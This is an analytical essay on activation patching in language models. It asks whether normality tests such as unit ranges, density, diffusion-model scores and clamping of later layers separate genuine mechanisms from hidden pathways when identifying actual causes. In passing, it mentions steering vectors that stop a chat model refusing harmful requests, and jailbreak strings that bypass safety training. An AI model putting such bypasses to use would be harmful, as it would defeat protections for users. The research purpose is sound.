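In one example from Grant and colleagues, a decision depends on the sign of y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄. On natural inputs h₁ always equals h₂, so they cancel and only h₃ and h₄ affect the decision. One input gives the state (1, 1, 1, 1), with y = 1, and another gives (3, 3, −1, −1), with y = −1. If a researcher copies only h₂ from the second input into the first, the state becomes (1, 3, 1, 1) and y falls to −1. Each unit's value still occurs on natural inputs, so the unit version counts h₂ = 1 as a but-for cause of the positive sign, even though h₁ cancels the effect of h₂ on every natural input.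 Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in practical networks, though it could arise if the layer's inputs vary in only a few dimensions.

Partial cancellation is enough to cause the same problem. An early unit whose effects on 1,000 later units cancel out was a cause under the modified definition because the tester could freeze 500 of those later units. The tester freezes them at their actual values, which are within the usual ranges if the actual input is ordinary. The unit version can still rule out the contrast value or the responses of the units left free, but it never rules out a freeze.

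Staying on distribution excludes a single extreme value under the updated definition, but not many small changes. Suppose 1,000 units feed a readout with a margin of 3, and each unit's contribution can fall by 0.05 without leaving its usual range. Lowering 60 contributions by that amount uses up the margin, and then almost any unit whose contribution can fall at all is decisive.

A unit's usual range is also hard to define. If the range covers 99% of the unit's values, then on average about 369 of GPT-2 small's 36,864 feed-forward neurons will be outside their ranges on any ordinary token, so ordinary runs would fail the test. The analyst could widen each range to cover every value ever observed, but the ranges would then keep growing as the analyst ran more inputs. The analyst could instead allow a few hundred exceptions, but the tester could then use them on the units that matter most.

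### Why denser does not mean more usual

The layer version lies between these two. A researcher could apply it by estimating a probability density from a layer's recorded states and ranking new states by that density. Among other measures, Grant and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each recorded state and adds the curves up. They reasonably treat low density as a sign that a state is less typical, but in a space with many dimensions, high density does not indicate that a state is usual.

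Suppose a layer has 768 units whose activations are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density of a state z is proportional to exp(−|z|²/2), where |z| is its distance from the mean. The average of |z|² is 768, so typical samples lie about √768 ≈ 27.7 from the mean. The density at the mean is e³⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁶⁷, times the density at that distance. Yet the chance that a sample falls within 20 of the mean is less than one in 10²⁸, because the region near the mean has so little volume.

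If density were the normality ordering, setting the whole layer to its mean would therefore count as far more normal than any state the network actually produces. The tester could also offset an extreme value in one unit by moving other units closer to their means. Moving 100 irrelevant units from about ±1 to 0 lowers |z|² by about 100, and setting one relevant unit from 0 to 10 raises it by 100. The density stays about the same, although a single unit would exceed 10 only about once in 10²³ draws. The proposal was meant to exclude such extreme values, but it allows them through the same kind of offsetting that made additive ranks fail.

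A better ranking would favour states whose density is close to that of typical samples, which here are about 27.7 from the mean. This would exclude the mean, but it would still admit a state with one unit at 27.7 and the other 767 at 0, because that state has the same density as a typical sample. The researcher would have to add other tests, such as whether each unit is within its usual range, or how far the state is from a flat surface fitted to the nearest recorded states, a measure Grant and colleagues also use.

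Density has an advantage over Euclidean distance in that rescaling the units doesn't change the ranking of states, because it multiplies all densities by the same constant. A nonlinear change of units, such as recording the cube of every activation, can still reorder the states.

A layer's state can also be unusual in ways that do not affect later layers. If the next layer's weights W send a vector v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v to the state h changes nothing computed through W. A measure of plausibility over the whole layer could still rate h + v as implausible. Grant and colleagues consider such departures harmless for many claims about the network, though not for claims about what each separate weight contributes. So an analyst might reasonably measure plausibility only in the directions that affect later layers.

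### Steered activations and prompts

The layer version could drop densities and require only that some prompt produce the layer's state. Mishra and colleagues show that this is too strict, because it would exclude steering. In steering, a researcher adds a fixed vector to a layer's activations at every token position to change the model's behaviour, for example to stop it refusing harmful requests. This is in effect a contingency that gives a whole layer non-actual values. Mishra and colleagues prove that, almost surely, no prompt produces the steered activations.

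Intuitively, prompts are finite strings of tokens, so their activations form only a countable set of points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one of these points is very unlikely to produce another. To prove this, Mishra and colleagues define a function g of the model's weights as the squared distance between a steered activation and some prompt's natural activation. If g is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point, then either g is zero everywhere or the weights for which it is zero have probability zero. So they need only one setting of the weights for which g is not zero, and they construct one for each case.

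The proof covers random steering vectors and vectors that researchers obtain by subtracting the mean activation on one set of prompts from the mean on another. It rests on several assumptions:

- The activation functions are real-analytic. GELU and tanh are, but the rectified linear unit is not.
- Training starts from random weights and takes a finite number of gradient steps.
- For vectors made from two sets of prompts, each set has at least two prompts, the prompts vary in length, and no set has the same token at some position in every prompt.
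- Activations are exact real numbers.

The last assumption is false of real hardware. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and reads up to 1,024 of them, which gives about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ prompts of full length. A vector of 768 numbers with 16 bits each has only about 10³⁶⁹⁹ possible values. Many prompts must therefore share a vector, and because states no longer outnumber prompts, we can't use that comparison to conclude that some states are unreachable. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out rounding, though a 4-bit version of one model gave similar experimental results.

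Their experiments used three chat models with about half a billion to one billion parameters, and ten prompts for each of two kinds of steering. The SipIt algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token on all the steered ones. SipIt assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original, so these failures do not rule out a longer matching prompt.

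They also tried prompts that began with up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. With 32 or more examples, one model complied more often, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. An unreachable state can therefore lead to the same kind of output as a reachable one, apparently through a different mechanism.

The theorems cover adding a vector but not overwriting a single neuron, though the countability argument suggests a similar result there. If so, requiring an exact match would exclude nearly every test, including very slight changes. The layer version therefore needs a standard for how close a match must be, which Mishra and colleagues leave for future work. When they replaced each steered activation with the nearest one SipIt could find, they usually recovered the original prompt. This shows which prompt the steered state was closest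 to, but not whether it was close enough to count as ordinary.

### A learned measure of plausibility

A generative model could learn the distribution of a layer's states without assuming a simple shape such as a Gaussian. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models on one billion activations from the middle layer of two Llama language models as they read web text. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from examples, so it can generate new examples from pure noise or move an odd example closer to its training examples.

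The generated activations resembled real ones fairly closely by the Fréchet distance, which Luo and colleagues used to compare the means and covariances of two sets of vectors. For the smaller Llama model, activations generated by their largest diffusion model had a distance of 0.53 from real ones, compared with 0.22 between two sets of real activations. Reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation from a small number of features, had a distance of 1.99. But a Gaussian with the right mean and covariance would also score well, so a low distance is only weak evidence that the diffusion model has learned which combinations of values occur.

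In a second, more informative test, Luo and colleagues added noise to real activations from the larger Llama model, denoised them with the diffusion model, and put the results back into the language model. The language model's loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder.

They suggest that a high diffusion loss might flag unusual activations, but did not test this. A low loss may not mean that a state is usual, for the same reason as with density. During training, a clean activation z and random noise ε are mixed in some proportion, and the model predicts ε − z from the mixture. In the Gaussian layer with 768 units, the best possible prediction for an equal mixture is zero, so the expected squared error is 768 + |z|². That is about 1,536 for a typical sample but 768 for the mean, which the layer practically never produces. A filter would therefore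 have to reject unusually low losses as well as high ones.

A researcher could use the diffusion model to repair a contingency instead of scoring it. Luo and colleagues repaired steered activations by adding noise and then removing it in 20 steps, and the language model wrote more fluently at the same steering strength. In a test for actual causes, however, the repair would also change units that the tester had not chosen, possibly including the candidate cause. A contingency that began with one variable could end up changing all 4,096 numbers in the activation vector.

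The diffusion model also treats every token position separately, and the main experiments cover one layer at a time. It can measure how plausible a vector is by itself, but not how well that vector fits the rest of the prompt or the earlier layers.

### Which inputs count as ordinary?

All these measures depend on the reference inputs. Luo and colleagues used web text and excluded the special token at the start of each document. For the chat version of the larger Llama model, which they had not used in training, the loss rose by 0.086 instead of 0.051, so web text represented that model's ordinary states slightly less well. Bleher's results were also somewhat sensitive to the choice of inputs, but reasonably robust to the step size and the margin.

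Suppose a unit contributes 5 to a readout when the text is in English and 0 otherwise, and the margin is 3. If the reference inputs include several languages, the unit version allows the contrast value 0, so the unit is a but-for cause of the readout's firing on an English prompt. If all the reference inputs are in English, the unit never varies, so it has no admissible contrast value and cannot be a cause. It is then a background condition, like oxygen in a forest fire. Researchers often study a task with a few hundred prompts built from one template, and everything those prompts share becomes a background condition in the same way.

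A wide reference set, by contrast, admits states that are normal for some inputs but not in the case being analyzed. Grant and colleagues therefore use a stricter test when an intervention is meant to make the network treat an input as belonging to a certain class. The new state has to resemble the natural states of that class, not just those of any class. To apply this test to actual causation, the analyst has to decide in advance what the contingency is supposed to represent.

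### When the actual input is unusual

Researchers often want to explain a model's response to a strange input, such as a string of apparently random characters that bypasses its safety training. Suppose the string pushes 200 units outside their usual ranges. Under a fixed standard, a witness counts only if it brings all 200 back. Changing one unit can be enough only if that also brings back the other 199, and under the modified definition, a witness that freezes any of the 200 at its actual value always fails. The standard therefore excludes most witnesses that remove only part of the odd activity, although they could show which part mattered.

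Halpern and Hitchcock's comparison with the actual world avoids this, because the witness only has to be as normal as the actual state. But the actual state is now very abnormal, so the comparison also admits other strange states that have nothing to do with the string. Conversely, if an ordinary prompt produces a state more plausible than 90% of ordinary states, the comparison excludes those 90% as witnesses. A researcher could admit a witness that meets either standard, which would solve the problem for the ordinary prompt but still leave the strange one with too many witnesses.

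### Frequency and proper functioning

Recorded activations show how often something happens, but a normality ordering may also need to represent how things are supposed to work. Halpern and Hitchcock think that people often substitute one kind of norm for another, since what is usual and what is proper tend to go together. But they also warn against confusing the two, as schools did when they treated left-handedness as a fault because it was uncommon and forced left-handed children to write with their right hands.

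In a network, the two can differ when a unit fails to activate. Suppose a chat model has a unit that makes it refuse harmful requests, but on one such request the unit stays inactive and the model complies. If the reference inputs are web text, the unit is almost always inactive, so its inactivity is normal. Turning the unit on makes the state less normal, so a rule that requires the witness to be at least as normal as the actual world excludes it. The unit's inactivity then doesn't count as a cause of the model's compliance.

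The researcher could instead use harmful requests as the reference inputs. If the model refuses 95% of them, the unit is usually on, so its being off is unusual and can count as a cause. Frequency gives the right answer here only because the researcher already knew which requests the model should refuse and the model usually refuses them. If the model refuses only 10% of harmful requests, the unit's being off is normal on both sets of inputs, even though the developers would regard it as a malfunction when the request is harmful.

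## Do on-distribution tests pick out the network's real mechanisms?

A researcher who overwrites an activation in a network and sees the answer change has found a witness for the but-for test. The Halpern–Pearl definitions do not depend on the route the change took to the output. Interpretability researchers usually care about the route, because they want to know how the network reaches its answer on ordinary inputs. An overwritten activation can change the answer through parts of the network that no ordinary input activates. If on-distribution tests reliably excluded such cases, that would be a good reason to use the tests as a normality ordering.

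Several studies have compared these tests with what networks actually do, but none tests a Halpern–Pearl definition directly. The researchers did not search for contingencies or check that causes were minimal, and they mostly report averages over many prompts, whereas an actual cause is defined for a single run. Their results still indicate which witnesses each test would admit.

### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

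Researchers often patch a direction instead of a single unit, because networks seem to represent many concepts by combinations of units. Patching along a direction v of length one changes a layer's activations from h to

h + (v·h′ − v·h)v,

where h′ is the layer's state on another input. The patch replaces the layer's position along v and leaves everything at right angles to v alone.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a network with three hidden units to show how this can mislead. On input x, the units have activations h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Unit h₁ is disconnected, since it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit h₂ is dormant, since it could affect the output but is always 0. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

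Suppose the actual input is 1 and the other input is 5. Patching h₃ gives the state (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Suppose the researcher instead patches along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which points equally along h₁ and h₂. The two inputs differ along this direction only because of h₁, but the patch raises both units by 2, giving the state (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has the same effect as replacing the input, although neither h₁ nor h₂ carries the signal to the output on any input.

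Direct calculations show that on-distribution tests do not reliably pick out the right patch. A test of each unit's range rejects the dormant patch, because h₂ is never 2 on an ordinary input. But the researcher could instead describe the layer by its positions along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2, together with h₃. The patched state then has the first value that input 5 produces and the other two that input 1 produces, so the dormant patch passes. A test of the whole layer's state rejects both patches, because natural states always have the form (x, 0, x). A limit on distance from the nearest natural state favours the dormant patch, which is the wrong one, because its distance is 2.45 and that of the patch on h₃ is 2.83.

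Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes sentences like "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to" with the name that appears only once. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train a direction in a feed-forward layer, adjusting it until patching along it changed the output as intended. Earlier research found that this layer contributed little to the task. Yet patching along the direction reduced the model's lead for the correct name by 46.7% on average, while patching the whole layer increased the lead by 8%.

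Makelov and colleagues then removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output. This should matter little if the direction belongs to the real mechanism, but the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. For a direction in the shared stream that passes between layers, a similar removal lowered the reduction only from 140.7% to 127.5%. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name usually overtakes the right one. The feed-forward layer has plenty of room for disconnected directions because its output weights discard at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so a successful patch does not show that the layer learned anything about the task.

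### Is the effect an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group had developed DAS, rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as an ordinary part of how networks spread information across units.

They argue that the removal test also rejects directions that belong to the real mechanism. In the three-unit network, patching h₃ raises the output from 1 to 5. Removing the part of h₃'s direction that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector raises the output only to 1.8. The real mechanism keeps only 20% of its effect, so it looks like an illusion.

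By the same calculation, the dormant patch keeps 40% of its effect, so here the test would favour the wrong direction. But this version of the test uses a shortened vector, while the original method rescales it to length one. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger. Direct calculation instead gives an output of 5 for both patches, because a network with a single output responds to only one direction in the hidden layer. The rescaled test therefore can't distinguish any two directions in this network. This doesn't discredit the test in GPT-2, where the layer's output weights can respond to up to 768 directions.

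Wu and colleagues also object that patching along the trained direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. GPT-2 completes 91.6% of these sentences correctly, and Wu and colleagues often see success rates around 85% in their own work, so they interpret 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that this standard is too strict. Several components usually carry the same signal, so a component that removes half of the correct name's lead over the wrong one is important even if it can't change the answer alone. The argument for contingencies is similar, since they allow a component to count as a cause without being decisive by itself.

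The two groups also disagree about which directions are real variables. Rotating the hidden layer of the three-unit network could give the dormant patch's direction the role of h₃ without changing the function the network computes. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two ways. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in their small example, but a similar rotation in a transformer would mix a feed-forward layer's activations with the stream that bypasses the layer. They also find it implausible that nearly every such layer contains two real signals that happen to cancel out. This is a reasonable judgment about how trained networks are likely to be organised, but the equations alone don't settle it.

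The groups later moved somewhat closer to agreement. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The conference version still describes the effect as an illusion, but adds that the effect seems strongest when the direction overfits a small dataset.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common interventions take a network from its natural states. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two classes of input. Another intervention replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and the third is a version of DAS for large language models. The researchers measured the distance between each original activation vector and its replacement, and the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to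 turn one set of vectors into the other. For all three interventions, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other.

Divergence of this kind can be harmless, as when it lies in directions that later layers ignore. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but influences the output after the intervention. A hidden pathway is compatible with the claim that a vector can control the output, but it undermines the claim that the network normally uses that vector.

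In their main example, four activations feed three hidden units:

- u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if the three units add up to more than 0, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the researcher adds this to each class B state.

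| State | h₁ to h₄ | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Second natural A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| First natural B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Second natural B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| First B after patching | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| Second B after patching | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

Both patches change the class to A. In the first patch, the change comes entirely from u₃, which is inactive in every natural state. Under the but-for test, the original activations are still a cause of the class B result, because changing them changed the class.

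Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched state to the nearest weighted average of natural class A states. This removes the change of class, which they take to confirm that divergence had produced it. But the correction also cancels the second patch, which worked through u₁, a unit that class A inputs normally use. Both patched states move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between the two natural A states, and the network assigns this midpoint to class B because it activates none of the three units. Because an average of natural states may not be natural itself, the correction can reject a patch that used no hidden pathway.

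A patched state can also appear harmless on one prompt and change the output on another. When Grant and colleagues extended the network to a third class, the first patched state gave class A when a separate context signal was below 0.75 and class C when it was above that. On natural inputs, the signal should not produce class C until it passes 1. This dependence on context matters little for actual causation in a single run, where the context is fixed, but it matters if a researcher wants to generalise from that run to others.

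As a partial remedy, they train the DAS direction with a penalty that grows as the patched activations move away from the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without reducing the success rate. In an artificial task with ten classes, a modified penalty cut that distance from 0.032 to 0.007 while success stayed above 99%, and the direction transferred better to classes outside its training set.

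Grant and colleagues did not test the modified penalty on a language model, and they warn that hidden pathways may remain even when divergence is reduced. The penalty applies to both harmless and pernicious divergence. It also pulls patched states towards an average, which in the table's example would be the midpoint that the network assigns to class B.

### Planted pathways

It is hard to check whether a test detects hidden pathways, because in a real network nobody knows which patches use them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a preprint, solved this by adding pathways of their own to four language models: GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each added unit computes

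a = max(0, u·x − b),

where x is the input to a feed-forward layer somewhere after the patched one and u is a chosen direction. The threshold b is slightly above the highest value that u·x reaches on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit is therefore exactly 0 on all those prompts, and the model's answers stay the same. If a patch pushes u·x above b, the unit becomes active and can change the answer.

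In one task the models chose a singular or plural verb, and in the other they chose "he" or "she" for a person described earlier in the sentence. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time and ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 combinations of model, task, layer, pathway type and random seed. The interventions included ordinary activation patches, mean-difference patches of various strengths, and several kinds of DAS.

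They classed a patch as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer but the answer reverted when they switched off the planted pathways. This label is itself a but-for test, so it misses cases where either the planted pathway or the ordinary mechanism would have produced the answer on its own. A second label covers some of these cases by marking patches where the planted pathways supplied more than half of the answer's lead.

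The pathways came in four types. Some used new units that were normally silent, some drove one existing neuron, and some spread their influence over 64 existing neurons. In these three types, individual units took values outside their usual ranges. The fourth type, the hardest to detect, spread its influence over 128 neurons and kept each between the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles of its usual values, so only the combination was unusual.

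### Why distance at the patched site fails

Liu and Chen first tested whether wrong-mechanism successes were further from natural activations at the patched site than genuine successes were. They measured the distance to the nearest recorded activation and the distance from a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest ones, which they call local PCA. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success has a higher value than a randomly chosen genuine success. A perfect measure scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a measure that tends to rank the two the wrong way round scores below 0.5.

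The table gives the range of average scores across the four models and two tasks. It also includes two tests of later layers, explained below.

| Test | Units leave their usual ranges | Every unit stays in range |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest recorded activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local PCA | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping later units to their ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Local projection, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

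On the pronoun task, both distance measures scored below 0.5 for every model and every type of pathway. As in the three-unit network, successes through the wrong mechanism were usually closer to natural activations than successes through the genuine one. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change can alter the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change.

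Distance did better with failed patches included and the second label used. Local PCA then scored between 0.65 and 0.80 on the pronoun task for pathways that took units out of range. So distance carries some information about whether a planted pathway is active. But a witness has to change the outcome, so the relevant comparison for actual causation is among successful patches.

Grant and colleagues also measure the largest change in output when the unusual part of a patched activation is added to natural activations. This measure was also unreliable, with scores from 0.23 to 0.87. A normality ordering based only on the patched layer could therefore admit the witnesses that use hidden pathways and exclude many that use the network's ordinary mechanism.

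### Checking the later layers

Liu and Chen's own method looks at what happens after the patch. For each later feed-forward neuron, they record its usual range over ordinary runs that give the same answer as the patched run. They then repeat the patched run while clamping these neurons, which means forcing any value outside the range back to its edge. Their score, the hidden-pathway contribution, is

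(lead before clamping − lead after clamping) / typical lead,

or zero if clamping increases the lead. The typical lead is the median over ordinary prompts. If the lead falls from 4 to 1 and a typical lead is 3, the score is 1.

This avoids the problem of units that are out of range on almost every ordinary prompt, because those units count only if the answer depends on them.

Clamping scored at least 0.82 on average for every model when the pathway took individual units out of range. These high scores are partly by design, because clamping a silent planted unit to its usual range switches it off, and Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success in almost the same way. The averages may also overstate how well clamping works. When Liu and Chen pooled the results across configurations, the scores for these pathways in GPT-2 on the pronoun task were only 0.68 to 0.77.

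The pathway that kept every neuron in range was a harder test, and clamping scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on it for the three larger models. Liu and Chen tried to detect unusual combinations by first projecting each later layer onto a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations. This raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but on the pronoun task it reached only 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen, which is no better than guessing.

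We could use clamping to restrict witnesses by requiring the outcome to change even when later units are clamped to their usual ranges. This would exclude many hidden pathways, but not unusual combinations of ordinary values. For example, the early unit that was a cause only when 500 other units were frozen would still count as a cause if the frozen values also occur in ordinary runs with the other output.

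### Searching for a witness finds the shortcuts

Under the Halpern–Pearl definitions, one suitable witness is enough to establish a cause, so a tester has reason to search widely. DAS is also a search, and Liu and Chen found that it readily uses hidden pathways. When they trained it on the modified models for the pronoun task, planted pathways that took units out of range supplied most of the lead in 81–100% of its successes. On the verb task, where the natural signal is stronger, that share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen.

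They then barred DAS from using the 32 main directions of variation at the site and the direction it had found in the unmodified model. Although this excluded most of the genuine signal, DAS still changed the answer on roughly 8–26% of the pronoun examples, mostly through planted pathways. A high success rate in such a search is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the direction.

In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers during training reduced the problem. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied mainly on these planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But the penalty did not help when DAS was barred from the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, and at least 92% of its successes still relied mainly on planted pathways. A restriction on later layers seems to work best when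 the search also has access to a genuine route.

### Do unmodified models have hidden pathways?

Planted pathways show what a test can detect, but not how often similar pathways occur in real networks. Liu and Chen also ran the clamping test on the original models, adding indirect object identification as a task. They counted a patch as suspicious if clamping removed more than a typical lead. With standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successful patches were suspicious for any model and task, and none were suspicious in Qwen.

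They also searched for directions outside the main ones. When they excluded only the first main direction and the usual DAS direction, the search succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, and none of those successes was suspicious. A plausible explanation is that the genuine signal extends beyond a few main directions, so the search could succeed without using a hidden pathway.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. In the same kind of search, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task were suspicious. All the suspicious cases were at the last token and involved neurons that are active on ordinary inputs but that the patch had pushed outside their usual ranges. Liu and Chen describe these only as candidates, because nobody knows the real mechanism in an unmodified model. Later layers might also compensate for clamping in ways that make an ordinary mechanism look suspicious.

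The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against pathways that take individual units out of range. In the modified models, the same criterion detected 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that used such pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that kept every unit in range. The test also covered only feed-forward neurons at the last token, and only every second layer in the two largest models, so it could have missed a hidden pathway through an attention head.

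Some of the numbers are also unstable. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and the clamping score fell from 0.86 to 0.76. They attribute this to small numerical differences that change which directions training finds. The ranking of the tests held across random seeds, so the finding that distance fails as a test is better established than any single score.

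### When the effect depends on the rest of the network

Even if a patch stays on ordinary routes, its effect can depend on the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) separate this dependence from the patched component's own contribution in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Let Y(m, r) be the model's lead for the correct answer, where m is 1 if the component's activation comes from the normal prompt and 0 if it comes from a corrupted prompt, and r is defined the same way for everything that bypasses the component.

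Noising, which corrupts only the component, measures Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1). Denoising, which restores only the component, measures Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0). The interaction is the difference between the two effects:

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0).

Suppose the lead is Y(p, q) = 2p + q + 3pq, where p is the component's activation, q is the rest of the network's, and both are 1 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Then Y(1, 1) = 6, Y(0, 1) = 1, Y(1, 0) = 2 and Y(0, 0) = 0. Noising gives an effect of 5 and denoising gives 2. The difference of 3 is the interaction, which comes entirely from the product term. If the corrupted prompt instead sets both activations to 0.5, noising gives 2.5 and denoising gives 1.75. The interaction is then 0.75, a quarter of its earlier value, because both activations change by half as much.

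Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this for smooth networks:

|interaction| ≤ ‖change in the component‖ × ‖change in the rest‖ × maximum curvature.

The curvature measures how far the later layers depart from a linear function in the region between the two prompts. If those layers are linear there, the interaction is zero, however far apart the prompts are. The theorem shows only that the upper limit on the interaction grows with distance. But when the researchers gradually moved six attention heads in GPT-2 small from their normal to their corrupted values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

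Denoising effectively tests the component under a contingency taken from the corrupted prompt, so the interaction measures how much this contingency changes the component's effect. If we score a fire as 1 and no fire as 0, the interaction between the lightning and the match is +1 in the wet forest and −1 in the dry one.

However, contingencies can still matter under the Halpern–Pearl definitions when the interaction is zero. In the readout that fires at a sum of 10, the contributions are added, so their effects on the sum do not interact. The small unit c still became a cause under the updated definition, because lowering b removed the sum's margin above the threshold.

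### Small changes can hide real causes

The interaction could suggest another restriction, which would admit only contrast values from prompts very similar to the actual one. A component's effect would then depend less on the contingency. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements in GPT-2 small support this. They ranked all its attention heads by noising and by denoising, then correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.996 on a verb task where the two prompts differed in one word. On indirect object identification, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it contained three different names. With three different names, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was only 0.15.

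But the more similar prompts hid part of the mechanism. Some heads help GPT-2 small detect that a name has occurred twice. Swapping the names still leaves one of them repeated, so these heads behave much the same. Using three different names removes the repetition and reveals their contribution. One of these heads had the second-largest effect by noising with three different names, but dropped out of the top 26 when the researchers swapped the names. A rule that favours small changes would therefore remove some real causes along with the interactions.

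Neither ranking was reliable alone. One head that copies the correct name into the answer had the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, at 2.575, but an interaction of −2.281 reduced its noising effect to 0.294, which ranked twelfth. Denoising, in contrast, understated the effect of the heads that detect repeated names, because restoring one of them in a corrupted run does almost nothing while the heads that use its signal are still corrupted.

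The label "backup" can also be misleading. Researchers had earlier identified four backup heads that behave much like the heads they back up. Three of the four had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were present, so they work alongside the main heads rather than substituting for them. Another backup head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after the researchers removed the main group. Of the earlier examples, the three heads are closer to the second fire source in the dry forest, and the other head is closer to the backup assassin.

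Groups of components can also interact. Replacing the 26 heads in the published circuit with their values from the corrupted prompt reduced the correct name's lead by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads added 1.44 to the lead when the circuit was intact and subtracted 1.08 when the circuit's values had been replaced. The sign of their effect therefore depended on the contingency, even though every replacement value came from a real prompt.

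Limiting the size of the change also doesn't ensure that a patch works through a mechanism the network ordinarily uses. In Liu and Chen's modified models, patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were often the closest to natural activations. A strict limit could therefore have kept many of them and excluded patches that succeeded through the right mechanism but needed a larger change.
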